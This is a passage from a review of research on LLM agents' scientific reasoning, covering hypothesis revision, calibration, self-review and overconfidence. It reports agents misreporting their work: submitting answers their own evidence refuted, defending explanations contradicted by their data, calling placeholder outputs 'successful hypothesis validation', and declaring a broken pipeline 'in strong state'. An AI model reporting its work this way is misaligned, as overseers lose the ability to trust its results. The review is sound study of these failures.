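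4. Judgement. An arrow leads from the evidence to the agent's interpretation, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Another arrow, marked "contradicts", runs from this judgement back to the hypothesis.
5. Commitment. The agent writes that simulations can contain errors and submits the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

A sound graph would have an arrow from the rejected hypothesis to a new one. Ríos-García and colleagues call the absence of this arrow a contradiction without repair. The agent also defended its answer with poor chemistry. It cited a signal split into four peaks as key evidence, but the corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six close neighbours and should give seven peaks.

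### How often agents tested and revised

Ríos-García and colleagues defined good and bad patterns of arrows and counted the traces that contained each one. The table gives these counts as percentages.

| What the agent did | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left a result unused | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
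| Never revised any hypothesis | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| Formed a hypothesis after seeing evidence | 65 | 63 | 78 | 51 |

The text of an appendix gives much lower rates of revision after contrary evidence, 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 per cent for GPT-4o. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 26 per cent, so they are probably mistakes.

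A trace counts towards the 68 per cent if the agent ignored evidence at least once, as Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains. The share of results that agents ignored could be far smaller. If an agent had an 11 per cent chance of overlooking each of ten results in a trace, the chance of at least one oversight would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69 per cent. Longer traces offer more chances to overlook something, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the most successful model and called the most tools, has the worst figure.

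The labelling rules probably raise the figure too. They classify every tool message as evidence, which would include a notice that a file has been saved, and an agent has no need to reason from that. This would help explain why the rate was higher in the procedural domains (82 per cent) than in those that required hypotheses (60 per cent).

But some of the oversights were serious. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 requested every known molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂ and received a list of twenty that included the right answer. It wrote that it would look through the list, then tried a structure of its own, methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate. That molecule has sixteen carbon atoms instead of the required eighteen, so it could not have been on the list.

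The low rate of revision should be judged on cases where evidence went against a hypothesis, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in response to evidence in 41 per cent of its traces and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23 per cent. For GPT-4o the figures were 21 and 24 per cent. A trace can contain both, but the figures suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the better model, revised a hypothesis more often than it ignored a contradiction that the labelling had picked up.

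A single test is sometimes enough. Ammonia alone distinguished the three candidates for the white precipitate, and a second test would have used up more of the sample. The label "untested" can also be debatable. In one example, the agent inferred several fragments of a molecule from its NMR spectrum and then asked for a mass spectrum. Ríos-García and colleagues count the inference as untested because the agent designed no experiment to check it. A chemist might call the request a sensible next step, since the molecule's mass could rule out some combinations of fragments.

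The 65 per cent in the last row concerns abduction most directly. Ríos-García and colleagues write that abductive reasoning occurs in these traces but that testing and revision mostly do not follow, so in Peirce's terms they locate the failure in induction. However, the pattern only requires a hypothesis to come after some evidence and draw on it, so it does not show that the evidence was surprising or that the hypothesis would explain it.

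Two experts also labelled particular kinds of behaviour in 773 traces from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which provides a check on the model's work. They found 1,433 attempts to validate a result, 1,465 cases in which an agent repeated tool calls without using what it had learned, and only 176 in which an agent recognised a dead end and tried something else. These counts do not depend on arrows, and they support the view that the agents often failed to learn from their results.

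### What the model and the scaffold contribute

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures to the models and very little to the scaffolds. Their main evidence is a two-stage statistical analysis. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions about every domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. The researchers estimated its ability, θ, from the formula

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

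where b is a question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The second stage used these abilities, along with the domain, the level of difficulty and the scaffold, to predict how often agents would succeed.

Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation that the analysis explained, the domain and level for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. An appendix gives a combined figure of 45.2 per cent for knowledge and reasoning.

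These percentages depend on what the researchers chose to vary. The three models differed greatly in ability, but both scaffolds were minimal. Neither scaffold required the agent to record a prediction or prevented it from accepting a hypothesis without evidence. A comparison of three similar models in very different scaffolds could have produced the opposite result. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more elaborate scaffolds. Their conclusion that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the failures therefore goes beyond what they tested.

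The small average also hides a large effect on GPT-OSS-120b. Switching from ReAct to structured tool calling raised its success rate from 0 to 100 per cent at building catalytic surfaces, and from 0 to 80 per cent at training predictors of material properties. Much of this gain was probably due to formatting, since 41 per cent of the model's traces contained malformed responses, such as missing tags. None of the eight versions of the researchers' statistical model allowed the scaffold's effect to vary by language model.

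In a second experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues tested whether a good start would help an agent. They copied the early steps of recorded runs into the history of new runs, repeating the tool calls so that the results were real. The agent then continued as if the steps were its own. Some runs received one or two steps from a successful attempt, some received all but the last one or two, and others received steps from a failed attempt.

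In procedural tasks such as training a predictor, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the success rate. In tasks involving unknown ions and molecular structures, early steps made little difference, and only a nearly complete successful run helped. Nearly complete failed runs cut the success rate on these tasks to 12 per cent or less.

Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that context cannot make up for a model's weaknesses. But early steps may contain little information in these tasks. Starting with the acid test would not help an agent that was going to add acid anyway, while a nearly complete run already contains the decisive ammonia result, so a competent chemist might show the same pattern. The reported results are success rates, which do not show whether the agents handled evidence differently after the inserted steps.

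### Whether the agents reason unscientifically

The paper's title states that AI scientists produce results "without reasoning scientifically", and the abstract adds that the resulting knowledge "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". The rates support these claims only if they are accurate and worse than those of people who do reason scientifically.

The study has no human baseline, so nobody knows how many records of chemists working on the same problems would contain an unused result or an untested idea. Most probably would. Wason's participants did poorly at testing their own rules, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) concedes that people do not spontaneously question their hypotheses without training, even though it cites Ríos-García and colleagues in support of a sceptical view of agents.

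The labelling probably overstates failure. Many of the bad patterns consist of a missing arrow, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. It also read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed links between a result and the agent's use of it much later. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the model's labels and arrows, but they seem to have judged only what it had marked, so their review would not have caught missing arrows.

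The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on current models, although several later papers examine similar behaviour.

The closest study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), tested ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 200 simulated chemical reactions. Each reaction followed one of 20 listed mechanisms. In each of up to five rounds, the agent chose the starting concentrations, and a program returned noisy measurements and a score for how well each mechanism fitted them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest agent, identified the mechanism more often than a conventional program that used the scores to choose experiments.

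Two language models graded 1,200 traces on four skills: updating beliefs, explaining how the remaining mechanisms differ, designing an experiment to separate them, and predicting what each would produce. The stronger agents did well at all four. The weaker ones often updated their beliefs correctly but were less reliable at designing experiments and making predictions. Grades from two independent chemists supported the finding about prediction more consistently than the one about design.

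Language models therefore do not always fail to revise their beliefs. But this was an easier test of revision. The agent received every hypothesis in advance, so it never had to think of a mechanism itself. It also received a new score for each hypothesis, so updating its beliefs largely meant reading a ranking.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) also found that prediction was the weak point. Its agents investigated a malfunctioning biological system and could restore its behaviour without identifying the cause. They had usually collected the evidence needed to distinguish the possible causes. When shown a single piece of evidence in isolation, they interpreted it correctly and revised their hypotheses. They could also find the decisive observation in a full record if they were told what to expect from each cause, but they could not work out those predictions themselves.

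This suggests that an agent may also fail to use a result because it never worked out what each hypothesis predicts. If it has not worked out how silver, lead and mercury(I) would each behave in ammonia, it cannot tell that a darkened solid matters. Its trace would look as though it had ignored the evidence, although the mistake happened earlier.

Some reports also describe agents that test their explanations well. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes one that repeatedly proposed explanations for unexpected results in a particle-physics analysis and ran targeted controls to check them. The paper presents selected episodes, and people interpreted the outcomes, so it shows that an agent can work this way, but not how often agents do.

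The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the title states. Three older models in simple scaffolds often failed to use their results, and sometimes kept a hypothesis they had just refuted. It is still unclear whether they did so more than people would, and whether the best current models still do.

### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can also test its method successfully and still be wrong about why it works. Eulig (2026) argues in the ICML workshop paper *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that researchers should measure three things separately.

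- Task outcome is whether the result is correct.
- Mechanism fidelity is whether the explanation is correct and holds under all the conditions the agent claims for it.
- Epistemic honesty is whether the agent states its uncertainty and limits, and revises its beliefs when evidence contradicts them.

Eulig's agents worked with a simulation of a light detector buried in glacial ice. Muons and electrons, two kinds of charged particle, both produce light as they pass through the ice. The agents had to find out whether the arrival times of the light could tell the two apart. A muon travels in a straight line, and its earliest light comes from one short stretch of the track, so much of it arrives almost together. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light spreads over about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). A good measure is therefore the fraction of light that arrives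 very early:

f(W) = (photons arriving within a time W of the first) / (all photons).

With W set to 1 nanosecond and the particle passing 10 metres from the detector, f averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the problem 20 times, five times with each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Ended with a timing measure that works across distances | Right-looking result, wrong explanation |
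|---|---|---|
| Open question | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Five required steps, including a search for errors | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The measure f supplied, with the physics behind it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A partly false hint | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The three agents that went wrong on the open question made the same mistake. Each measured the fraction of photons in roughly the first quarter of an event's total duration, whereas f uses a fixed time. At 10 metres this gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that light from electrons arrives in a sharper initial burst, but the opposite is true.

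The difference really came from the number of photons. An electron event typically had about eight times as many as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a few very late ones. These stretched the event's duration and left most of the other photons in its first quarter. The difference disappeared at 25 metres, where both kinds of event had only about four photons. The fixed window of 1 nanosecond would have exposed the error on the same data, but none of the three agents tried it.

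Eulig's standard for a correct answer is lenient. An outcome counts as correct if the agent's method, applied again to the agent's own data, reproduces the difference the agent reported at the distances it used as evidence. None of the three agents had found the measure that works more generally.

The case with the false hint shows why honesty needs its own score. The prompt stated that electrons produce more early light, and all five agents rejected this after looking at the data. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and explained that the geometry of a muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It defended this claim even though its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, hardly more than the 6.52 for electrons.

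Eulig also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt and found the same pattern in three of the eight episodes. The abstract of *Position* on the ICML website gives four of eight. The fourth is probably an episode that the full paper classes as an ordinary failure because the agent's own data did not support the result it reported.

When the prompt required the five steps, Claude Opus 4.6's reports no longer gave wrong explanations. This was mostly because the agents gave up on timing and instead counted photons or combined several measures, without offering a mechanism. Both Gemini models defended a wrong explanation under the same prompt. The prompt also set the distances, so the steps may not have caused the whole change in Claude's reports.

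Eulig proposes a simple check that does not rely on the agent's judgement. A researcher takes the stated explanation, works out which particle should score higher at a distance the agent did not use to justify it, and compares this with the simulation. The check caught four of the seven wrong explanations. Eulig found the other three only by computing f on the same data, which required already knowing the right measure. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new episodes.

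This is a small study of one physics problem, and Eulig alone classified the episodes. It shows that agents can produce results that look right while explaining them in ways their own data contradict, but it can't be used to estimate how common this is.

### What a trace can establish

An agent can change its mind without saying so in its written reasoning. In one example from Ríos-García and colleagues, GPT-4o was setting up a molecular simulation and mistook a folder for the file it needed. They present this as a run in which the agent never revised any of its six hypotheses. But the agent later named a file inside that folder in a command, so it had apparently corrected the mistake without writing that it had been wrong.

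Takahara and Mizoguchi observed something similar in an agent that planned its work without their protocol. It moved from hypotheses to tests, from tests to evidence, and then to further hypotheses or tests, but it never wrote down a belief and updated it. They say this makes its judgements difficult to trace. An agent may still change its beliefs without recording them.

The opposite error is also possible, since a model may write reasoning that has no influence on its answer. In Science News, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares this to someone who is told over the phone to do ten crunches and makes the right noises without moving, so the trainer doesn't know. The article also reports that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach right answers. The pre-eclampsia experiment avoided this problem by changing the model's internal activity, which can't be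 done with a trace alone because it contains only text.

These doubts affect the three measures differently. Eulig's test of mechanism fidelity checks whether a published explanation agrees with the data, and a false explanation misleads readers regardless of what happened inside the model. A claim that an agent ignored a result is more open to these doubts, because it is about how the agent reached its answer.

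Zhang and Li argue that no single run can prove that an answer came from the evidence. For any trace, they can imagine two agents that would both have produced it word for word, though only one would have changed its answer if the data had been different. Anyone who sees only the original run has to give both agents the same score.

This shows that a trace isn't proof, but neither is a human scientist's notebook, which can still be good evidence. Zhang and Li suggest a more useful test, in which they ran the same agent on edited copies of the data. They kept the evidence for the right answer in one kind of copy, removed it in another, and reversed it in a third so that it supported a different answer. An agent received credit only if it answered correctly on the original data, changed its answer or flagged the problem when the evidence was missing, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

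By this standard, the Claude agents' score on the single-cell questions fell from 95 to 41 per cent. They often noticed that the data had changed but kept their answers. The benchmark's own scoring did not penalise this, and the agents still received 77 per cent of the credit after the evidence was gone.

Zhang and Li's measure may be too strict in one respect, because it would give no credit for keeping the original answer and reporting that the data conflict with it. A biologist who knows that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells might reasonably do this if a data set indicated otherwise, because the data could be mislabelled.

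One experiment tested whether prior knowledge kept agents from following the evidence. It hid the gene names on ten tasks, so that agents could not rely on what they had learned about the genes in training. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The agents were evidently able to analyse the data, but when they recognised the genes, they often relied on what they already knew.

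## Why a model's confidence in its own hypothesis misleads the loop

Zhang and Li's agents often kept their answers after the supporting evidence was gone. In a hypothesis loop, this does little lasting harm if a later step can overrule the agent. In many loops, however, that later step relies on the model's own estimate of whether its hypothesis is right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the hypotheses that such a model rates at 70 per cent, about 70 per cent turn out to be true. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

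B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated in forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Stating 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the hypothesis is true and 0.81 if it is false. A model that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 regardless of which hypotheses are true.

A model's confidence ratings help in choosing between hypotheses only if they discriminate, meaning that true hypotheses tend to receive higher ratings than false ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If 35 per cent of a model's hypotheses are true, the model can be perfectly calibrated by rating every one at 35 per cent, even though the ratings are all the same. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis received a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5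 is no better than guessing.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured both qualities in coding agents. Three models each attempted 100 programming tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then read the task and the finished patch (the changes made to the program) and estimated the probability that the patch worked. This reviewer could read files but not run the code. Tests then showed which patches had worked.

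| Model | Average predicted success (%) | Actual success (%) | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 | 35 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 22 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 27 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three models would have scored better by stating 50 per cent every time. Their confidence was also a poor guide to which patches worked. Even for the best of them, GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95 per cent confidence interval for AUROC ran from 0.46 to 0.70, so it may have done no better than chance. These models are no longer the strongest available, and a patch is not a scientific hypothesis. But the claim that a patch fixes a bug can likewise be true or false, and tests settle it more cleanly than most experiments would.

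### Ranking, accepting and stopping

A model's confidence can affect a hypothesis loop in three ways. First, it can help rank the candidates to test. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) lists a model's internal confidence among the signals that guide the search for ideas, alongside human experts, scientific rules and outside tools. Second, confidence can determine whether the loop accepts a hypothesis, as in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which uses a threshold of 0.8. Third, it can end the loop, when an agent is confident enough to submit its answer without another test.

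Ranking hypotheses depends only on discrimination, so a model that overstates every probability by the same amount still puts the candidates in the right order. Accepting hypotheses at a fixed threshold also depends on calibration. If the threshold is 0.8 and only a third of the hypotheses that the model rates at or above it are true, two thirds of what the loop accepts will be false.

Stopping the loop too early is also harder to correct than a bad ranking. A bad ranking wastes an experiment, but the result of that experiment can reveal the mistake, whereas a loop that has stopped collects no further results with which to correct the error.

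### What an approval is worth

Suppose a model reviews its own hypotheses and approves 90 per cent of the true ones and 80 per cent of the false ones. These figures are invented, but a false approval rate this high is plausible. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reviews gave 72 per cent of failed patches a probability of 0.7 or more.

Suppose also that half of the hypotheses are true before the review. Out of 200 hypotheses, the model approves 90 of the 100 true ones and 80 of the 100 false ones. Of these 170 approvals, 90 (53 per cent) are for true hypotheses, so one approval should raise belief in a hypothesis from 50 to 53 per cent.

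The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds. Bayes' rule says that

new odds = old odds × Pr(approval | true) / Pr(approval | false).

The old odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the new odds are 1.125 to 1. An agent might instead consider only the review's 90 per cent approval rate for true hypotheses, ignore its approval rate for false ones, and treat an approval as nine-to-one evidence. Its confidence would jump from 50 to 90 per cent. After three rounds, the odds would be 9³, or 729 to 1, which is a confidence of 99.9 per cent.

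Three approvals justify more belief than one only to the extent that each review had a separate chance of finding the fault. If the reviews were fully independent, the odds would rise to 1.125³, or about 1.42 to 1, a probability of 59 per cent. If the second and third reviews repeated the first, belief should stay at 53 per cent. When one model reviews the same evidence three times, the right figure is probably somewhere between the two.

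A laboratory test that passes 95 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones is far more informative, because one pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 19.

| Evidence | Belief after one pass (%) | Belief after three passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check, misread as nine-to-one evidence | 90 | 99.9 |
| Self-check, independent reviews | 53 | 59 |
| Self-check, fully correlated reviews | 53 | 53 |
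| Laboratory test, independent repeats | 95 | 99.99 |

The self-check would need to give 25 independent approvals to match one pass in the laboratory. The laboratory figures assume a well-chosen test, however, and hot water would not be a good test for telling silver from mercury(I).

The self-check is more informative when it rejects a hypothesis than when it accepts one. It rejects 10 per cent of true hypotheses and 20 per cent of false ones, so a rejection halves the odds that the hypothesis is true, lowering its probability from 50 to 33 per cent. But it rejects only 15 per cent of the hypotheses in this example.

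A model's approval of its own hypothesis can also provide no evidence for it. The model that reviewed its silver hypothesis in the first section would have approved lead or mercury(I) on the same grounds, so the ratio was 1 and its confidence should not have changed.

### Self-correction without feedback

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent after two rounds.

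Although these models gave up correct answers, the underlying problem is the same as in overconfidence, because their review could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Such a review does the most harm to a model that is usually right, since most of the answers being reviewed are already correct.

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains, including Reflexion's, depended on a scaffold that checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop when they matched. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. But each question had only five options, so replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random untried options would have raised accuracy to about 88 per cent in two rounds.

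Self-Refine's advantage on a writing task had a different cause. The first prompt left out instructions that were included in the later request for feedback. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 per cent before self-correction and 75.1 per cent after it.

They also tested whether several copies of GPT-3.5 could correct one another by debating. Debate with nine responses in total scored 83.0 per cent on the mathematics problems, lower than the 88.2 per cent from a simple majority vote among nine answers generated separately.

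Later work makes the "cannot" in Huang and colleagues' title too strong as a general statement. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues the opposite, and that same year Aviral Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. Training on problems with checkable answers also rewards a model for catching mistakes before it finishes. But *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a remaining "blind spot", and the coding experiment shows that models released two years after Huang and colleagues' study could still be poor judges of their own finished work.

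### Shared errors

When one model both proposes and judges a hypothesis, a gap in its knowledge affects both steps. If its knowledge lacks the fact that mercury(I) forms a white chloride, the model will leave mercury(I) off its list of candidates and will not detect the omission when it reviews them.

A model can even overlook a gap it noticed earlier once it sees a finished solution. One of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before any attempt, an agent estimated a 45 per cent chance of success and warned that the exact name of the setting would be hard to know without an outside reference. Another agent built on the same model read the finished patch and estimated 82 per cent because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

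Asking different models may not solve the problem. When three models predicted success or failure before attempting the tasks, they all made the same prediction on 87 per cent of tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. This agreement could reflect shared optimism rather than a shared misunderstanding of the tasks, since three models that each predicted success 95 per cent of the time would agree on about 86 per cent of tasks even if their predictions were otherwise independent. Either could just as easily mislead a scaffold that treated the three votes as three pieces of evidence.

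### Self-preference

A model may also favour a hypothesis because the model itself wrote it, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because the model's own answers may really be better, as *Play Favorites* (2025) and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) both point out. *Beyond the Surface* therefore compares the model's ratings of its own answers with independent ratings of the same answers.

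Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another source of error. A model that cannot answer a question may also judge other answers to it poorly. They measured how strongly a judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again. Only the difference between the two results can count as self-preference.

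Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference remained. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5 per cent, 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some models did favour their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0 per cent, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

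A false hypothesis can pass because of self-preference or because the question is hard for the judge, so this result matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Using a different model as judge removes self-preference, but it does not help if the question is just as hard for the new judge.

Telling a model that it is judging its own work can by itself bias its judgement. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The models wrote no text, so a judge could not recognise its own style. In unlabelled comparisons, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

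The researchers then labelled sets of similar quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets with the first label averaged about 4.9 out of 7 and sets with the second about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. Story ingredients are a matter of taste, so the effect may be smaller for scientific hypotheses, but a scaffold can easily avoid the risk by not telling the judge who proposed each hypothesis. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a compatible result: self-preference was stronger when a judge recognised an output as its own.

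Self-preference does not explain the overconfidence in the coding experiment. On a smaller set of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro each judged both models' patches, and both were overconfident about both sets. GPT's average confidence was 74 per cent for its own patches and 51 per cent for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72 per cent for its own and 91 per cent for GPT's.

### Early commitment

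A model may settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning that is supposed to support it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting off written reasoning at eleven points, from the beginning to the end. At each point they asked the model for its answer several times and measured the share of answers that matched the one it gave after its full reasoning. They called this share "confidence", although it measures how settled the answer was, not a probability that the model stated.

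If the share rose steadily, the reasoning seemed to contribute to the answer. If it was high from the start, the model had probably committed to an answer early. Gai and colleagues classified a trace as prematurely confident when the rank correlation between this share and the position of the cut was below 0.4. They then used another language model, o3-mini, to check the traces for logical flaws.

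| Test | Flaws per prematurely confident trace | Flaws per other trace |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Legal reasoning | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference is large for common-sense questions but small for science questions, which are closer to a hypothesis loop. On the common-sense questions, it also appears among correct answers, so it does not arise only because early commitment leads to wrong ones. At a slightly higher cut-off of 0.5, 12.5 per cent of the prematurely confident traces with correct answers contained a flaw, compared with 3.7 per cent of the others.

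The auditing model may have made mistakes too. In one published example, the question is which idea a man called James might *not* like. The audited model reasons in its trace that James would probably favour option D, then chooses option A. Gai and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but someone looking for an idea James dislikes has good reason to reject one he would favour.

If a model in a hypothesis loop commits early to its first guess, its later review would serve to justify that guess. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 run that submitted a refuted ester fits this pattern because the agent dismissed the contrary spectrum as a possible simulation error. But nobody probed the agent's answer partway through the run, so early commitment is only one possible explanation.

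Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) give a more extreme example in *ResearchGym*. They took five machine-learning papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent built on GPT-5 did this in 1 of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the original paper's method.

In an additional run, the agent received a short description of the missing method, which generates extra practice data for a program that learns by trial and error. The agent predicted that the program's average return, the total reward it collected in an attempt, "should improve substantially". It later declared that its "Pipeline is in strong state" when the average return was about 17, compared with a baseline of 3,395. Its logs recorded no generated practice data at any checkpoint, so the experiment was not testing the method.

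Each optimistic statement followed a change to the code or the launch of a job, not a good result. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose this run because it was striking, but they report subtler overconfidence in many other runs. In one of its other runs, training had crashed, and an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the log had not changed for about eight hours. It suggested that the output might be "buffered", or waiting to be written to the file, and kept waiting.

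*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports similar behaviour in four attempts at autonomous research. The agents described meaningless outputs, including placeholder rewards, as "successful hypothesis validation". The paper suggests that training models to be agreeable may be responsible, but does not test this.

Stronger models seem less prone to simply repeating failed actions. *TIDE* (2026) measured the share of an agent's actions that repeated a cycle which had just led nowhere. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, this share was 32.0 per cent for the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was at most 0.2 per cent in each of five environments. Agents stuck in such loops concentrated their probabilities on a few actions, which the paper interprets as overconfidence. But language models also tend to continue patterns in the text they have just read, so the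 repetition itself may have made further repetition more likely.

### Certainty over a short list

A model can compare its candidates well and still be too confident, because the true hypothesis may be missing. This is the bad-lot objection in numerical form. For any listed hypothesis H,

Pr(H) = Pr(H | the list contains the truth) × Pr(the list contains the truth).

GPT-5 found 71.2 per cent of the possible causal networks in one of HypoSpace's harder settings. If every network was equally likely to be the true one, GPT-5's list had a 71.2 per cent chance of containing it. An agent that assigned its top network a probability of 90 per cent, assuming the list was complete, should therefore have assigned it only 64 per cent once it allowed for networks missing from the list.

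The ResearchGym runs show that a list of candidate methods can look varied and still be narrow. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. The agents invented methods with names such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, but in all of the more than 20 runs that Garikaparthi and colleagues examined, they added small trainable components to the model and penalised changes to whatever mattered for earlier categories. An agent could become very sure which of these methods was best without considering a different kind of solution.

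No study seems to have directly measured whether agents lower their confidence to allow for hypotheses they have not listed. The ResearchGym evidence shows that the agents' lists were narrow, but it does not show what probabilities the agents would have assigned to them.

### Rehearse: worse judgements late in a run

Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, studied how a model's judgement changes over a research run. In each round, an agent proposes a change to a machine-learning program, trains the program, and keeps the change if the score improves. Good ideas become rarer as the easy improvements run out. In public logs of such runs, 70 per cent of changes helped in the first two rounds, but only 43 per cent did from the sixth round on.

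Ji and Ding built 366 pairs of proposed changes from 39 tasks. In 296 pairs, one change had worked and the other had not. In the other 70, both had worked but one had helped more. Three language models read a description of each change and the reason it might help, then judged which change was better without seeing the results. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and its verdict counted only if it chose the same change both times.

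| Successful changes already made | Pairs with a verdict (%) | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 76 | 82.8 |
| Three or more | 85 | 56.9 |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The judges became more willing to decide as they became less accurate, a pattern that Ji and Ding call the "confidence cliff". Wrong verdicts rose from about 13 to about 37 per 100 pairs.

The judges saw the current state of the task and the two proposals but no record of previous attempts, so there is little reason to think that earlier success made them overconfident. The later choices may have been harder in ways the judges did not recognise. Ji and Ding acknowledge that they observed the effect of a run's length without controlling it, so late decisions may differ in other respects. Their measure of certainty is also indirect, since a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders would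 not necessarily state a high probability.

The pattern is still a problem for a loop that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop testing. Late in a run, when withholding a verdict matters most, the model's readiness to give one doesn't reveal that its judgement has become unreliable.

### When confidence carries information

The same study gives good evidence that a model's judgement can help rank hypotheses. On the 296 pairs in which only one change had worked, 79.5 per cent of the judges' verdicts were right, even without any history. Ji and Ding also tested ranking in live runs on a program that trains a small language model. Proposing several changes and running the first produced an average final improvement of 6.9 per cent, about the same as proposing only one. Running the one the judge ranked highest raised this to 8.4 per cent. A wrong choice wasted one training run,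 but the loop kept a change only after training had shown that it worked.

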